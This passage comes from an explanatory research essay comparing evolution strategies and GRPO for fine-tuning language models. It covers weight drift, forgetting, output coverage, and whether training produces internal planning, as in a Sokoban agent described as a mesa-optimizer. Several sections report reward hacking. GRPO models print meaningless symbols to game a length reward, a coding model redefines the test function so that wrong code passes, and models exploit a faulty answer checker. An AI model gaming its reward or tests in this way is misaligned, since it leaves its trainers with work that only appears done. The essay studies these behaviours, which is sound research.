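where α is the step size, N is the number of noisy copies, Zᵢ is the normalized score of copy i, and εᵢ is the noise on this weight in that copy. The noise is unrelated to the scores, so the update averages zero. Its average square is α²/N² times the sum of the squared scores. Normalizing the scores makes their squares add up to N, so the average square is α²/N. With d such weights, the expected squared length of one update is α²d/N. The random movements in successive updates are independent, so their squared lengths add, and after T steps the expected squared distance from the start is:

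α² × T × d / N

This is a random walk, in which the typical distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. It doesn't slow down when the model stops improving, because normalizing rescales the differences between the copies' scores to the usual size even if they are due only to luck. The next update is then as large as the earlier ones.

In a real network many weights affect the score, but this hardly changes the distance. Dailey and colleagues show that the same formula very closely approximates the length of an update even when the scores depend on the noise. The directed part adds at most α² to the squared length, which is negligible next to the random part.

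Drift that leaves the training score unchanged can still change the output on other inputs. For the original two-weight unit, the null direction is (1, −3). With a step size of 0.01 and 30 copies, 30,000 updates typically move the weights about 0.32 along it. This changes the output on (1, 1) by about 0.2 while leaving the output on the training input (3, 1) the same.

Weights also drift under gradient training, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) measured this in one layer of a language model during pretraining. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights moved 65% as far as an unconstrained random walk would have early in training, and 30% as far late in training. The steps increasingly cancelled each other out, so the weights stayed in a shrinking region. The drift formula for ES assumes that nothing holds the weights back.

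### ES and GRPO on the same language model

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, tested these ideas on Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights. They trained it with ES and with GRPO on four tasks: the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, mathematics problems, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each task had 200 training examples. ES used 30 noisy copies, a noise scale of 0.0015 and a step size of 0.00075. These are the accuracies when they trained a separate model on each task:

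| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5% | 74.5% | 75.1% | 78.6% |
| Mathematics | 61.8% | 68.8% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 74.9% | 68.1% | 76.5% |
| BoolQ | 83.7% | 86.6% | 87.2% | 88.1% |

Over 300 steps, ES matched or beat GRPO on every task but used about 11 times as much computation. At 100 steps, it used 3.7 times as much.

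Hoy and colleagues then trained one model on the four tasks in turn, with 100 ES steps for each, and measured how far its weights had moved from the original. The drift formula predicts the ES distances from the settings alone. For the first task, 0.00075² × 100 × 4.02 billion / 30 is about 7,540, and its square root is about 87. The measured distance was 87.28, and the later predictions were just as close:

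| After training on | ES, predicted | ES, measured | GRPO, measured | ES relative to GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 | 87 times |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 | 107 times |
| Chemistry | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 | 91 times |
| BoolQ | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 | 94 times |

The formula assumes that no weight affects the score, so its accuracy means nearly all of the distance is random drift. In a separate 500-step run, the squared distance grew almost perfectly linearly with the number of steps, at a rate within 4% of the prediction for both Qwen and a Llama model. GRPO's distance levelled off after about 50 steps. Under ES, the main exceptions to this drift were the parameters that rescale activity between layers. In many layers, these moved quickly at first and then stopped, which suggests the task constrains them.

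GRPO left about 88% of the weights almost unchanged, compared with 2% to 4% for ES. In a typical weight matrix, the ES update was spread over about 1,100 independent directions, and the GRPO update over 60 to 103.

The two updates were nearly perpendicular. Their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was between 0.0001 and 0.0003. That is still larger than the value of about 0.00002 typical of two random directions in 4 billion dimensions.

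Hoy and colleagues attribute the right angle between the ES and GRPO updates to random drift. In their simplified model, both methods make the same useful change and ES adds a long random walk. But if the ES update had contained the whole GRPO update plus random drift, the cosine after the first task would have been about 1/87, or 0.011, and the measured value was about a hundred times smaller. Either the two methods made different useful changes, or most of GRPO's much shorter movement also had little effect on the score, and the published measurements aren't enough to tell which.

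### What a shared basin tells us

Despite these differences, Hoy and colleagues found no barrier between the two solutions. They mixed the weights of the ES and GRPO models in different proportions, moving in a straight line from one model to the other. The mixed models scored close to what the accuracy of the two original models would suggest, and sometimes better. Accuracy should have dropped somewhere along the line if the models were in separate basins of the loss, so in this sense the two solutions share a basin.

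The drift helps explain how this is possible. Most of the distance between the models lies in directions that hardly affect the four tasks. At a noise scale of 0.0015, each noisy copy is about 95 from the centre of the cloud, which is slightly farther than the model drifted in 100 steps. ES can learn only if copies at this distance still do the training task reasonably well, so it makes sense that a random movement of similar length barely lowered the training score.

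The result counts against the possibility that the two rules found separate solutions with much worse weights between them. It is much weaker evidence about what the models do elsewhere, because the accuracies along the line were for the trained tasks, and two networks can share a basin and still disagree about anything those tasks don't test. In the two-weight unit, for example, the training loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between the solutions (0.3, 0.1) and (0, 1), but the output on the new input (1, 1) changes from 0.4 at one end to 1 at the other.

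Even on the trained tasks, two models that are both right 75% of the time may get different questions wrong, and their average accuracy would not show this.

A more demanding test would look for movement within the basin that changes a specific property of the network. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes a method for this. The method starts from a trained network and steps along nearly flat directions, choosing those that change a second property of the network. After each step it makes 12 small corrections, and it rejects the step if the task loss is still above a set limit. A trainer could use this method to find out how much a network's behaviour outside the task can vary at the same training score. Random drift also moves along nearly flat directions, but it doesn't aim at any particular change.

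### Whether drift causes forgetting

A language model has many abilities that a fine-tuning task never tests, so drift could damage them without affecting the training score. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reported such damage in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights on Countdown and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its best after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its peak. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO.

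The timing fits the drift formula, which predicts that the weights keep moving after learning has stopped. But the experiment shows only that distance and forgetting increased together. Abdi and colleagues didn't vary the drift separately to see whether the forgetting changed with it.

The results from Hoy and colleagues are more mixed. After training on all four tasks, the ES model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen 3.7 points, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's had risen 0.8 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3.

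ES also had a larger effect on tasks it wasn't currently training on. Hoy and colleagues measured how much the model's output probabilities shifted on those tasks and divided that by the shift on the current task. The ratio averaged 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, though it varied a lot between runs. Some of these side effects were helpful. Under ES, chemistry accuracy rose from about 63% to 69% before the model had trained on any chemistry questions.

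ES sometimes made models forget earlier tasks. In a single run with a Llama model, Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 37.4% just after training on that task to 20.3% after training on the other three tasks, while under GRPO it rose slightly. With the Qwen model, 300 ES steps per task caused much more forgetting of earlier tasks than 100 did.

In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (August 2026), Ba, Zheng and colleagues objected that the evidence from Abdi and colleagues came from one model, one training task, one test of earlier abilities and a small training set. They argued that the model might have overfitted to that small set rather than forgotten broadly.

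Three models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights were trained with both ES and GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and a fourth was trained on harder mathematics. ES moved the weights 41 to 44 times as far as GRPO, but abilities outside the training task mostly survived. For the three GSM8K models, average single-answer accuracy on five other tasks changed by +0.1, +1.5 and −0.5 points under ES, and by +0.7, +2.3 and +0.9 points under GRPO. ES did better than GRPO when the models had many attempts at each question.

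Ba and colleagues also found that most of the individual weight changes were unnecessary for the training task. They undid every change of 0.0015 or less, which reset 78% to 93% of the changed weights, and the models kept most of their improvement. This test doesn't show how the small changes affected other abilities. We also shouldn't read too much into how few of the changes were large, because a random walk produces many small changes and a few large ones too.

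The objection holds for the first study but only partly for Hoy and colleagues, who used four tasks, two outside tests and a second family of models. Their training sets were also small, with 200 examples per task. Together, the studies suggest that ES can cause forgetting but doesn't always, and that the risk is highest in long runs on little data.

None of the three studies isolated the effect of drift. Increasing the population from 30 to 120 copies would be one way to do so. According to the formula, this would halve the distance after the same number of steps, with little change to the useful part of each update. If drift causes the forgetting, there should be less forgetting with 120 copies.

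Results from small control tasks suggest the opposite. Nisioti and colleagues trained networks on tasks that kept changing, for example by reversing the effect of the controls, and compared ES with PPO and several variants designed for such changes. They scored each method by how well it learned each task minus how much it later forgot. ES was clearly ahead of every gradient-based method in 8 of 18 settings, and no gradient-based method was clearly ahead of the evolutionary methods in any setting. Methods also did better when more of the noisy copies of their solution could solve both the current task and the next one.

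So the flatness that smoothing favours may protect a network from forgetting, while drift works against that protection. Which effect is stronger could depend on which abilities are scored. When two control tasks alternate, ES is scored on both in turn and can settle on weights whose noisy copies do well at both. A language model learning Countdown is never scored on general knowledge, so ES doesn't favour weights that keep that knowledge robust. GRPO doesn't either, but it moves the weights much less.

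## How models trained by each rule behave

Large differences in weights may not affect what a language model writes. A more direct test is to train the same model on the same reward under each rule and compare the outputs. Researchers have done this for ES against GRPO and similar methods, measuring whether the model exploits a flaw in the reward and how many problems it can still solve when given several attempts.

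### A reward for short answers

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give brief answers. They wrote the shortest correct answer to each question and penalized the model for every character its response was longer or shorter than that answer. They trained on only two questions. One was "Solve: 3+5=", and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds. Because the reward depends only on length, answering "#" to the first question earns the same reward as answering "8". Researchers call it reward hacking when a model exploits such a gap between the reward and what the trainer wanted.

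A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from what GRPO maximizes, so a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. It is the average natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one, taken over text that the fine-tuned model writes. If the original model gave two words probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the fine-tuned model reverses them, the divergence for that choice is 0.83.

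Qiu and colleagues ran each setting four times, for 1,000 updates per run. Both methods generated 30 responses per question at each update. They tried GRPO without a penalty and with ten values of β from 0.01 to 1, and they gave ES no penalty at all. They then tested the models on eight new questions, such as "Name one primary color". These are the settings that reached an average reward above 0.85, with standard deviations across runs:

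| Method | Reward | KL divergence | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs |
| GRPO, β = 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO, β = 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| ES, σ = 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

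In the hacked runs, GRPO's model produced short strings of meaningless symbols. The averages exclude these runs, so the first two rows describe only the runs that went well. This may be why GRPO's KL divergence is lowest with no penalty, even though a penalty should reduce it.

ES reached similar rewards without hacking, and its results varied much less between runs. It also seems to have changed the model's output less. At rewards of 0.919 and 0.911, its KL divergence was about half of GRPO's. But with four runs each, that gap is a little under two standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

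The strength of the evidence on hacking depends on how many GRPO runs hacked, and "sometimes" could mean one or several. The two GRPO settings where hacking occurred had eight runs in total, and the two ES settings in the table also had eight. If both methods were equally prone to hacking and three of these 16 runs hacked, all three would be GRPO runs about one time in ten. If five runs hacked, all five would be GRPO runs about one time in 80.

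The reward also changes little with response length. A response scores 1 if its length is exactly right and 0 if it is 2,000 characters off, so an average score of 0.919 means a typical miss of about 160 characters. "The capital of France is Paris." is 26 characters longer than "Paris" and scores 0.987. A model can therefore earn nearly all of the reward with ordinary short sentences, and meaningless symbols would add little.

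### Why ES might resist a hack

Qiu and colleagues give two main reasons for the difference. First, ES optimizes the average score of many noisy copies of the model. They argue that models near a hacked solution in weight space rarely score well, so the average is low even if the hack itself scores well. Second, GRPO adds randomness at every token, which gives it many chances to find, by chance, a single token that hacks the reward.

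The argument about neighbours depends on how easily noise in the weights breaks the hack. Suppose a model that answers properly scores 0.92, and so do its noisy copies. A hacking model scores 1, but some of its noisy copies give long answers that score 0.6. The hack's average falls below 0.92 only if more than a fifth of the copies do this, so ES would favour the hack unless it depends on finely tuned weights.

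Some hacks are probably very robust to noise. Printing one symbol and stopping, whatever the question, may survive it better than answering correctly. Qiu and colleagues didn't measure this, but they could have by adding noise of the size ES uses to copies of the hacked GRPO models and checking how much reward the copies kept.

The argument about tokens concerns how the trainer first finds a hack. With two questions per update and 30 responses to each, GRPO samples about 60,000 responses in 1,000 updates. A nonsense response with a one-in-10,000 probability would turn up about six times. If it scored higher than 29 other responses that all had the same reward, its advantage after GRPO's usual rescaling would be about 5.4 standard deviations, so the update would strongly favour it.

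ES finds hacks less easily in this experiment because each noisy copy always picks its most probable next token (greedy decoding). A symbol with a probability of one in 10,000 appears only if the noise in the weights makes it the most probable choice. If one copy then hacks and the other 29 tie, the update moves the weights only about 9% of the way towards that copy, because the step size is half the noise scale. The hack spreads only if smaller moves in the same direction also help.

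So greedy decoding could explain part of the result. That part would still be a difference between the two methods as people use them, but it wouldn't come from noise in the weights. Running ES with randomly sampled tokens would separate the effect of greedy decoding from the effect of the noise.

Poor tuning of GRPO is a less convincing explanation. Qiu and colleagues tried four learning rates as well as different values of β. At the two lowest rates, GRPO's rewards stayed close to the original model's. Only the highest rate, with a weak penalty or none, reliably moved most responses close to the target length, and the hacking occurred in those runs. But β = 0.0167 prevented hacking at almost the same reward as the best ES setting. So GRPO needed a penalty that ES didn't, and finding the right one took a search.

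The KL penalty can reduce performance much more on other tasks. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO to write code, which learned to define its own version of the test function in 49.8% of responses so that wrong solutions passed. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the hack, but mostly by preventing learning, and accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. A different penalty reduced hacking to almost zero while keeping most of the accuracy gain, so switching to ES is not the only way to avoid the trade-off.

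### Hacks that are easy to find

Neither of the advantages that Qiu and colleagues describe applies when a hack is already common at the start of training, because the trainer doesn't need luck to find it and it probably survives small changes to the weights. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studied GRPO in this situation, using an automatic checker that accepted some wrong answers. Over training, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

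The experiment used only GRPO, but ES would probably also learn to hack the checker. Its noisy copies would differ in how often they gave wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the copies that did so more often would score higher. The weighted average would then move the weights towards more hacking.

Evolution strategies (ES) select for whatever the score measures, so they have no general protection against reward hacking. Results from methods that don't use gradients support this. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) argues that keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to make outputs that exploit a scoring error common. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that stronger optimization widens the gap between the measured reward and the true one, even when the trainer leaves the weights alone and just selects the best of several outputs.

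Abdi and colleagues criticized Qiu and colleagues' work for relying mostly on one dataset and not examining how models degrade as training continues. Both criticisms apply to the claim about hacking, which is based on a single task with two training questions. A model that hasn't hacked after 1,000 updates might also do so later. The larger comparisons below reward answers that match a known solution, which gives models much less opportunity for this kind of hack.

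### How many problems stay within reach

A model's accuracy on a single attempt doesn't show what else it could have answered. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each answer to a problem is right with probability p, independently of the others, pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. In practice, researchers draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random set of k contains at least one of them:

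pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 32 answers are right, pass@1 is 6% and pass@16 is 76%.

A model's reliability and its coverage, the range of problems it can solve at all, can change in opposite directions. Suppose one model always solves six problems out of ten and never solves the other four. It scores 60% at pass@k for any k. A second model that solves each of the ten half the time scores 50% at pass@1 but nearly 100% at pass@32, so it is less reliable but has wider coverage.

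Two papers from August 2026 found that ES preserves more of this coverage than reinforcement learning. In *Beyond the Best Guess*, Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), from the same laboratory as Qiu and colleagues, tested Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. They trained six smaller models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with both ES and GRPO. They trained three larger models on harder mathematics with ES and compared them with models that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning.

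On GSM8K, ES typically caught up with GRPO at two samples and scored higher with more. With enough samples, the original Qwen2.5 models overtook the GRPO versions but never the ES versions. The pattern was similar on the harder mathematics, although the 32-billion-weight ES model was clearly ahead on only one of three tests.

Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that a 7-billion-weight model gained and lost through training:

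| Test | Gained, ES | Gained, RL | Lost, ES | Lost, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 56 | 33 | 15 | 49 |
| Minerva | 22 | 16 | 6 | 40 |

These gains suggest that ES did not preserve coverage merely by learning very little. On more than a quarter of the problems it lost, the reinforcement learning model gave nearly the same wrong answer every time. The ES model's wrong answers were more varied, so another attempt is more likely to succeed. When the researchers chose each model's final answer by a vote among its answers, ES also overtook reinforcement learning as the number of answers grew.

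Ba and colleagues, a separate group, found the same pattern in the four models they had also tested for forgetting, with the two methods matched on estimated computation. They tested the three GSM8K models on that task and five others, including code and science questions, and the fourth, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, on four mathematics benchmarks. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Model | Pass@1: original | GRPO | ES | Pass@32: original | GRPO | ES |
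|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

GRPO gave better single answers than ES on all four models, but ES had better coverage. In 15 of the 18 combinations of model and task in the GSM8K experiments, GRPO fell below the original model at both 16 and 32 samples.

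Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. ES made the 7-billion-weight Qwen model slightly worse at single answers, even on GSM8K itself, where accuracy fell from 91.8% to 91.0%. The model's coverage hardly changed, possibly because it learned almost nothing from ES. For the DeepSeek model, ES leads GRPO by 0.9 points at pass@32, and more than half of that lead comes from one extra problem on a 40-question test.

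The Llama result is more persuasive, because ES raised both measures by 1.8 points. Ba and colleagues also tried training with each method in turn, using half the training budget for each. Llama's pass@32 was 76.5% after ES followed by GRPO, lower than with GRPO alone, so wide coverage after ES doesn't necessarily survive later training with GRPO.

### Why GRPO narrows the range

A policy gradient tends to strengthen answers that are already common. Suppose a model solves a problem by a familiar correct method with probability 0.5 and by a rarer correct method with probability 0.1, and gets it wrong with probability 0.4. The average reward is 0.6. If the model has one raw score for each option, the gradient changes each score in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and 0.6. The familiar method gains 0.20, the rare one gains 0.04 and the wrong answer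 loses 0.24. The gap between the two correct methods' scores widens even though both earn the same reward. On a problem where only the rare method works, the model is then less likely to try it.

Hayes and colleagues attribute the wider coverage under ES to its tendency toward flat regions, where changes to the weights do less damage to what the model has already learned. Ba and colleagues attribute it to variety among the noisy copies. For example, if two copies solve a problem with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, one attempt from each gives at least one success 84% of the time, compared with 75% for two attempts from a single model with a probability of 0.5.

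But the trainer discards the copies and keeps one model. Ba and colleagues prove that the updated model keeps the advantage if its success rates stay close enough to those of a reward-weighted mixture of the copies. The condition is strict. For a mixture that beats the old model by one percentage point at pass@32, the theorem guarantees an improvement only if the average KL divergence between the two sets of success rates is below about 2 × 10⁻⁷. The theorem shows how variety among the copies could help, but it doesn't show that variety caused the measured gains.

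Neither explanation accounts for the fact that ES and policy gradients can optimize the same average reward. If ES scored randomly sampled answers and used very little noise, its average update would follow the same gradient as a basic policy gradient method, and it would also tend to strengthen common answers. The difference must come from something else, such as larger noise, random drift in the weights, GRPO's modifications to the basic rule, or how each method samples answers during training.

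Greedy decoding may also explain why GRPO gains more at pass@1 and ES keeps more variety. Hayes and colleagues trained ES with greedy decoding but sampled GRPO's answers at random. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and the most likely wrong one 0.35. Greedy decoding already earns full reward, so raising 0.4 further helps ES only by making the noise less likely to reverse the order. GRPO's sampled answers are still wrong 60% of the time, so training keeps pushing the right answer's probability towards 1. With no KL penalty to limit this, the answers become less varied.

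The difference in sampling can't be the whole explanation, because Ba and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model with random sampling under ES and still found slightly higher coverage than under GRPO. But this was also the one model whose average coverage did not fall below its original level under GRPO. A fairer test would give both methods the same sampling and compare models with equal pass@1, stopping GRPO early if necessary.

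### From behaviour to goals

The conciseness reward fits at least two goals, "answer briefly" and "write very few characters". The ES models seem to be trying to answer briefly, while the hacked GRPO models seem to be trying to write very few characters. However, the test questions were short factual ones much like those in training. Determining either model's goal would require a different kind of test, such as asking for detailed instructions that are useless if cut short. An ES model that still answered in one word would be pursuing brevity over helpfulness, even though it had never produced nonsense.

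A GRPO model that prints symbols in reply to every question might have a stable tendency to minimize length, or training might have damaged its ability to answer. The KL divergence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because either would change the output probabilities.

Coverage is even further from goals, because it measures what a model can produce given enough samples. Two models with the same aims could have different pass@32 scores, and two with different aims could have the same score. Coverage could still affect which goals later training can instil. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that a model sometimes produces, so a model with a wider range gives later training more behaviours to strengthen, wanted or unwanted.

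## Whether the rule affects the growth of internal search

Researchers have found internal planning in a network trained by policy gradients, and an internal predictive model in agents trained by weight perturbation. The tasks and architectures were different, so we can't conclude from these results which rule is more likely to produce search.

### A planner trained by policy gradients

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the agent behind most of this evidence. The agent plays Sokoban on a small grid with four boxes and four targets. Its network has no built-in planning procedure or model of the game's rules. Each layer keeps a set of memory values for every square of the board and updates them from neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere. The most-studied version has three such layers and runs through them three times before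 each move. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels.

The agent learned by a policy gradient, which combines trial and error over its moves with exact derivatives inside the network. The reward had no term for planning.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. When they made the trained agent wait for a few steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory gained nothing from waiting. The benefit of waiting therefore depended on the architecture, even though both networks were trained with the same type of rule.

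Bush and colleagues trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, on the memory values of an agent of this design. From the values for each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto that square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network's memory already contained information about much of what the agent was going to do.

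Together, the decoded answers form routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grow at once over the first few moves, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, a standard planning method that works from both ends of a problem. When they made the agent wait for five steps, giving it 15 more passes through its layers, the decoded routes predicted its later moves increasingly well.

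To test whether the routes controlled the agent's behaviour, they built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They then changed its memory, adding the pattern for "never" on the short route and the pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size:

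| Layer changed | Agent takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million moves early in training. The copies whose plans were easier to decode also gained more from waiting.

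### Whether the planner searches

A network can have a plan without having compared it with others. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) defines search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own copy of the agent and found a plan that predicted box movements 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy, but they couldn't find where the network stored a value for each plan. The benefit of extra thinking time also didn't match how much work A*, a standard search algorithm, would need to solve the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search explicitly.

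The agent sometimes gained time to think by walking in circles early in a level, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Its plans were worse than usual when it started circling and improved faster than usual while it circled. Making the agent wait six steps before it moved removed about three quarters of the early circles. Circling could increase its total reward. Four extra steps lose it 0.4 points and finishing a level earns 10, so the steps are worth taking if they raise the chance of finishing by more than four percentage points. The same trade-off would exist under ES, because it comes from the reward.

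Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights:

1. The network marks possible pushes next to the boxes and targets.
2. Its recurrent weights extend these into routes, a little further on each pass.
3. A wall or other obstacle produces a negative signal, which travels back along the route and erases it.
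4. If two routes for a box conflict, the one with stronger activity suppresses the other.

The network stores the routes in 59 of its 96 memory channels. Erasing what those channels held from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. In a level with two equally good routes, normally only one was still active after a couple of steps. When the researchers removed the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed active. They also found the main parts of the mechanism in four other training runs.

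Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer that acts in an environment. It generates alternatives, discards blocked ones and lets the rest compete, which is search in a fairly broad sense. But it doesn't calculate a total score for each complete plan. Shorter routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. Someone who requires an explicit score for every plan could reasonably say this network plans without searching.

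### A predictive model trained by weight perturbation

In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) studied whether an agent would learn to predict its surroundings without being directly rewarded for prediction. They used population-based REINFORCE, a black-box method closely related to evolution strategies (ES).

Each agent had two networks. One chose actions from an observation, and the other took the previous observation and action and produced a new observation. At every step, the agent saw the real environment with some probability and otherwise saw the second network's output, with no signal to distinguish the two. The trainer scored only the agent's task performance, so the second network never received a prediction loss.

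In one task, the agent had to move a cart to swing a hanging pole up and keep it balanced. It still managed this when it saw only 10% of the frames. At 5%, it succeeded about half the time. The second network had learned to fill in enough of the missing frames for the agent to act sensibly.

To test what this network had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new controllers entirely inside the learned model and then moved them to the original task. Some could swing the pole up and balance it briefly. Transfer worked best with models from agents that had seen about 3% to 5% of frames. Agents that saw much more could do the task without good predictions, so training favored good predictions less.

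The models were far from perfect. In one model, the pole came to rest at a tilt. In a grid game, a typical model made reliable predictions only for moves down and to the right, which was enough to collect rewards. Architecture mattered here too. A convolutional model with 1,201 weights, which treats every part of the grid alike, led to better play than a fully connected one with 10,650 weights.

A predictive model is useful for planning, but these agents didn't search. The model predicted the result of the action the agent had just taken, and the controller never used it to compare alternative actions. The designers had also built in a component for the model and connected its output to the controller. Freeman and colleagues didn't train the same agents by backpropagation, so we can't tell whether the training rule affected which model emerged. The experiment does show that weight perturbation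 can produce a useful model of the environment when the task creates a need for one.

### The argument that search is simple

Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons to expect training to produce search. The first is compression. A general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than turn-by-turn directions through one long maze. If training favours short descriptions, it might find the general procedure even when the network is trained on only one maze.

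The second reason is variety. Training can't prepare a separate response for every situation if there are too many of them, whereas a network that searches can work out a response when the situation arises. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a total of P bits of optimization to spend, where one bit is enough to halve the remaining options. The environment has N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a network that can do x bits of search for itself costs f(x). Each situation then gets this much optimization:

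(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 1,000 bits, and building a network that can do 10 bits of search takes 200 of them. With 10 kinds of situation, a network without search gets 100 bits for each kind, and a network with search gets 80 + 10 = 90. With 100 kinds, the network without search gets 10 bits for each, and the network with search gets 8 + 10 = 18. The two are equal at 20 kinds, and search is better above that.

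That break-even point doesn't depend on P. A training rule that makes less progress with the same computation, as weight perturbation usually does, has a smaller P. In this model, search is still worthwhile when there are more than 20 kinds of situation, but a rule with a P below 200 bits can't build it. The rule could also change f(x), if some routes to a search procedure are easier for one rule to follow than for another. Hubinger and colleagues don't estimate P or f(x) for real training methods.

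### The argument that search is expensive

One objection to the compression argument is that it ignores running time. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order, which is too slow for a long list. Programmers often prefer short programs because they take less time to write, but that reason doesn't apply to gradient descent. It adjusts a network with a fixed number of layers, so any computation used for search is unavailable for good rules of thumb. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this objection, since they expect a penalty on running time to make search less likely.

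The Sokoban agent is evidence against the strongest version of the objection. Gradient-based training produced a planner even though the network has only nine layers of sequential computation per move, not counting its input and output stages. These limits may have shaped its method, though. It extends many routes in parallel, relies on local rules of thumb, and spreads its planning over several moves. A programmer would probably have chosen a quite different method.

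Neither argument gives much reason to expect a difference between backpropagation and ES. Running a given network takes the same amount of computation whichever rule trained it. The task determines how much variety there is, and the architecture determines how many steps of computation the network can do before each move.

The compression argument could give slightly more reason to expect internal search under ES, because ES selects for weights that still work after small random changes, and such weights need fewer digits to write down. But a network whose weights can be rounded isn't necessarily running a short program, because a lookup table could also tolerate rounding.

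Search might even be unusually sensitive to noise in the weights. Suppose a recurrent network extends a plan one square at a time, using the same weights for each square. If noise weakens the signal by 5% per square and nothing restores it, only 36% of it is left after 20 squares. A rule of thumb that uses those weights once would lose only 5%. ES would then favour the rule of thumb, or a form of planning that restores the signal as it goes.

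This is speculative, but researchers could easily test it by adding noise of the size ES uses to the Sokoban agent's weights and checking whether its long plans fail before its simpler skills do.

### Genes, weights and loops

Another argument against search in neural networks compares them with brains built by evolution. The unfinished post *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk* points out that genes build structures that operate repeatedly during an animal's life, so a single mutation can add the kind of repetition that search needs. In an ordinary feedforward network, each weight operates only once per forward pass. A search procedure would therefore need a separate copy of its machinery in each layer, and the post argues that gradient descent is unlikely to build all those copies.

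The post acknowledges in a footnote that recurrent networks reuse their weights, so its argument doesn't apply to the Sokoban agent, which is recurrent. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a feedforward network trained on Sokoban, so networks without recurrence may be able to plan too.

This argument is about architecture, and switching from backpropagation to ES doesn't add loops to a feedforward network, because both rules adjust the same weights. The comparison with evolution also fails because ES normally changes the weights directly. Hubinger and colleagues note that DNA specifies the brain only indirectly, and this bottleneck may create pressure for compact designs such as search. A trainer could create a similar bottleneck by having a small network generate the weights of a larger one, but either rule could train the small network.

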